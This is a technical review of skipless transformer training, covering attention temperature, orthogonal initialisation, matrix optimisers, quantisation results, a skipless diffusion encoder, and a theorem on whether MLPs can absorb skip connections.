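The multiplier doesn't change what the network can compute, because the query weights could absorb it, but it changes how those weights learn. It also makes it harder to keep tokens distinct, because it reduces the scores to about a tenth of their size by the last layer. With heads of size 64 and a sequence of 512 perpendicular tokens, the last token would give itself roughly half its attention in the first layer but only 0.4 per cent in the last. Attention in the upper layers is therefore almost uniform at initialisation, but training loss was still lower with the temperature schedule than without it. This optimiser seems to work despite considerable merging in the upper layers, though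 confirming this would require measuring the cosines between tokens during training.

The full recipe reached a loss of 2.67 nats. Replacing the temperature schedule with normalisation of the queries and keys left the loss at about 7.4, close to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. The next table separates the effect of the initial weights from that of the optimiser.

| Network | Chosen weights, AdamW | Default weights, matrix optimiser | Both |
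|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 12 layers, accuracy | 78.1% | 77.0% (SOAP) | 80.8% |
| Language model, 24 layers, loss | 6.48 at step 20,000 | about 7.38 (KL Shampoo) | 2.67 |

Either change alone recovers most of the image classifier's lost accuracy, but the language model needs both. The two rows differ in both depth and task, so these results can't show which difference makes the language model harder to train.

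### What the optimiser contributes

AdamW rescales each weight's step separately. SOAP, Shampoo and Muon use the structure of the whole gradient matrix, and papers often call them second-order optimisers. In an idealised version of these methods, a gradient with singular value decomposition $G=USV^\top$ becomes the step $UV^\top$, so the weights move as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong.

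Ji and colleagues argue that such steps also preserve the orthogonal weights. They show that one idealised step with learning rate $\eta$ moves an orthogonal matrix away from orthogonality by an amount of order $\eta$. For a step that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a simple stand-in for Adam, their bound is of order $\eta\sqrt d+\eta^2d$.

Part of this difference is just step size. At the same learning rate, the sign step changes a typical entry by $\sqrt d$ times as much, or about 28 times at width 768. If both steps had the same overall size, random signs would stretch no direction by more than about twice as much as the other step does. The argument therefore depends on the signs following a pattern, as they may well do in real gradients. The measured gap between AdamW and KL Shampoo is better evidence than the bound.

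The skipless model reached a lower final loss with KL Shampoo than with Muon, but it trained more slowly. On four H100 processors, it took 1.70 steps per second with KL Shampoo and 4.60 with Muon, compared with 4.77 for the standard model with AdamW. Most of the slowdown comes from KL Shampoo, since the standard model also slowed, to 1.56 steps per second, when trained with it.

### Why remove skip connections from a language model

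The aim of this work is quantisation, which means storing and transmitting a model's numbers with fewer bits. Rounding to a few bits works badly when a few entries are far larger than the rest, because they force a coarse scale on the others. Excess kurtosis measures such outliers and is zero for a normal distribution. After 50,000 steps, it averaged 115 in a standard network and 0.01 in a skipless one with the same learning rate and otherwise the same recipe.

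In a skipless layer, every output entry is a weighted sum of many input entries, so outliers average out much as in the central limit theorem. A skip connection instead carries each large entry forward unchanged. However, tokens can have nearly normally distributed entries and still be identical to one another.

The table gives average accuracy on eight common-sense tests, where guessing would score about 35 per cent. The last two columns show results with 8-bit weights and with activations (the token representations inside the network) rounded to 8 or 6 bits.

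| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit activations | 6-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194M, skips, AdamW | 44.9 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| 194M, skips, KL Shampoo | 45.2 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| 194M, skips, KL Shampoo, orthogonal weights | 44.9 | 43.8 | 35.3 |
| 194M, skipless, full recipe | 43.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| 730M, skips, KL Shampoo | 48.4 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| 730M, skipless, full recipe | 45.7 | 45.6 | 35.0 |

The third row weakens the case for removing skip connections. With orthogonal initial weights, the smaller standard model did slightly better than the skipless one at 8 bits, and the skipless model was clearly ahead only at 6 bits. The larger standard model was not tested with orthogonal initial weights, so its steep fall at 8 bits may be partly due to its default ones. At 16 bits, the skipless model's deficit grew from 1.7 points to 2.7 as the models got larger. Each result comes from a single training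 run, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

### A skipless encoder in an image generator

In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues simplify the query and key weights further. Both start from one shared random orthogonal matrix $O$:

$$W^Q=\sqrt{1-\rho}\,O+\sqrt\rho\,W^Q_{\text{default}},\qquad W^K=\sqrt{1-\rho}\,O+\sqrt\rho\,W^K_{\text{default}}.$$

This leaves one constant to tune instead of two. The value of $\rho$ was 0.1 for a generator with 458 million parameters and 0 for one with 675 million. With $\rho=0$, heads of size 64 and 256 tokens per image, a token almost perpendicular to the others has an attention weight of nearly 90 per cent on itself.

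Only the encoder, which has 12 or 14 blocks, is skipless. They trained with Muon and scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The distance fell from 8.98 to 7.68 for the smaller generator and from 7.27 to 6.81 for the larger. A standard version of the smaller generator, with the same split of blocks between encoder and decoder, scored 8.82.

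Without the chosen initial weights, the distance for the smaller skipless generator rose to 9.86. The accuracy of a linear classifier on its best encoder block fell from 60.9 to 38.6 per cent, and most of its features looked collapsed when plotted. As with ViT-Base under SOAP, a matrix optimiser let the network learn something from default weights, but much less than from the chosen ones.

### A skipless network computes a different function

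The recipe imitates one effect of a skip connection at the start of training. However, Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) prove in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* that a feed-forward layer with no biases and no skip connection can almost never compute the same function as a layer of equal width that has a skip connection, whatever weights it learns.

No choice of weights makes a SwiGLU layer reproduce a skip connection's contribution $x$. Each hidden unit multiplies two quantities that both shrink to zero with the input, so halving a small input cuts the layer's output to about a quarter, whereas the skip connection's contribution is only halved. The same argument applies to stacks of SwiGLU layers of any depth.

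An ungated GELU or ReLU layer can absorb its skip connection, but only for a set of weights with measure zero. A wider layer can do so for almost all weights, because $\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z)=z$ lets pairs of hidden units with opposite inputs reproduce the layer's input. This generally requires $d$ extra hidden units, a quarter more than the usual $4d$. The question is still open for stacks of ungated layers.

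The theorem does not cover normalisation layers, but its conclusion follows directly for a pre-norm block. Without its skip connection, a pre-norm sublayer (including attention) gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$, because normalisation removes the difference in scale, whereas with the skip connection the outputs differ by $x$.

A trained skipless block is therefore not a standard block in another form, so it is not surprising that its features behave differently in segmentation and object discovery. However, the theorem concerns only exact equality. Mijoski and Karbevski note that two different blocks can approximate each other arbitrarily closely, so the theorem does not show how large the difference is or which network is better.

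### What has been tested

| Skipless part | Layers | Size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base classifier | 12 | width 768 | ImageNet, with labels |
| ViT-Small feature extractor | 9 to 12 | width 384 | Images, without labels |
| Language model | 24 | 194M and 730M parameters | Web text, 512 tokens at a time |
| Encoder of an image generator | 12 and 14 | 458M and 675M parameters in the whole generator | ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels |
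| Translator between image and text vectors | 1 | one transformer layer | Image and text embeddings |

The translator comes from *DuoJEPA*, which reuses the initial weights from *Cutting the Skip* and found no benefit from deeper skipless translators.

These experiments did not test language models with more than 24 layers, more than 730 million parameters or contexts longer than 512 tokens. The 730-million-parameter model is wider than the smaller one but no deeper, so comparing them tests the effect of size but not depth. The language models also use plain GELU layers, whereas many current ones use SwiGLU, which lowers the cosines between tokens and might make the recipe work at greater depth. The experiments did not cover audio, video or fine-tuning.
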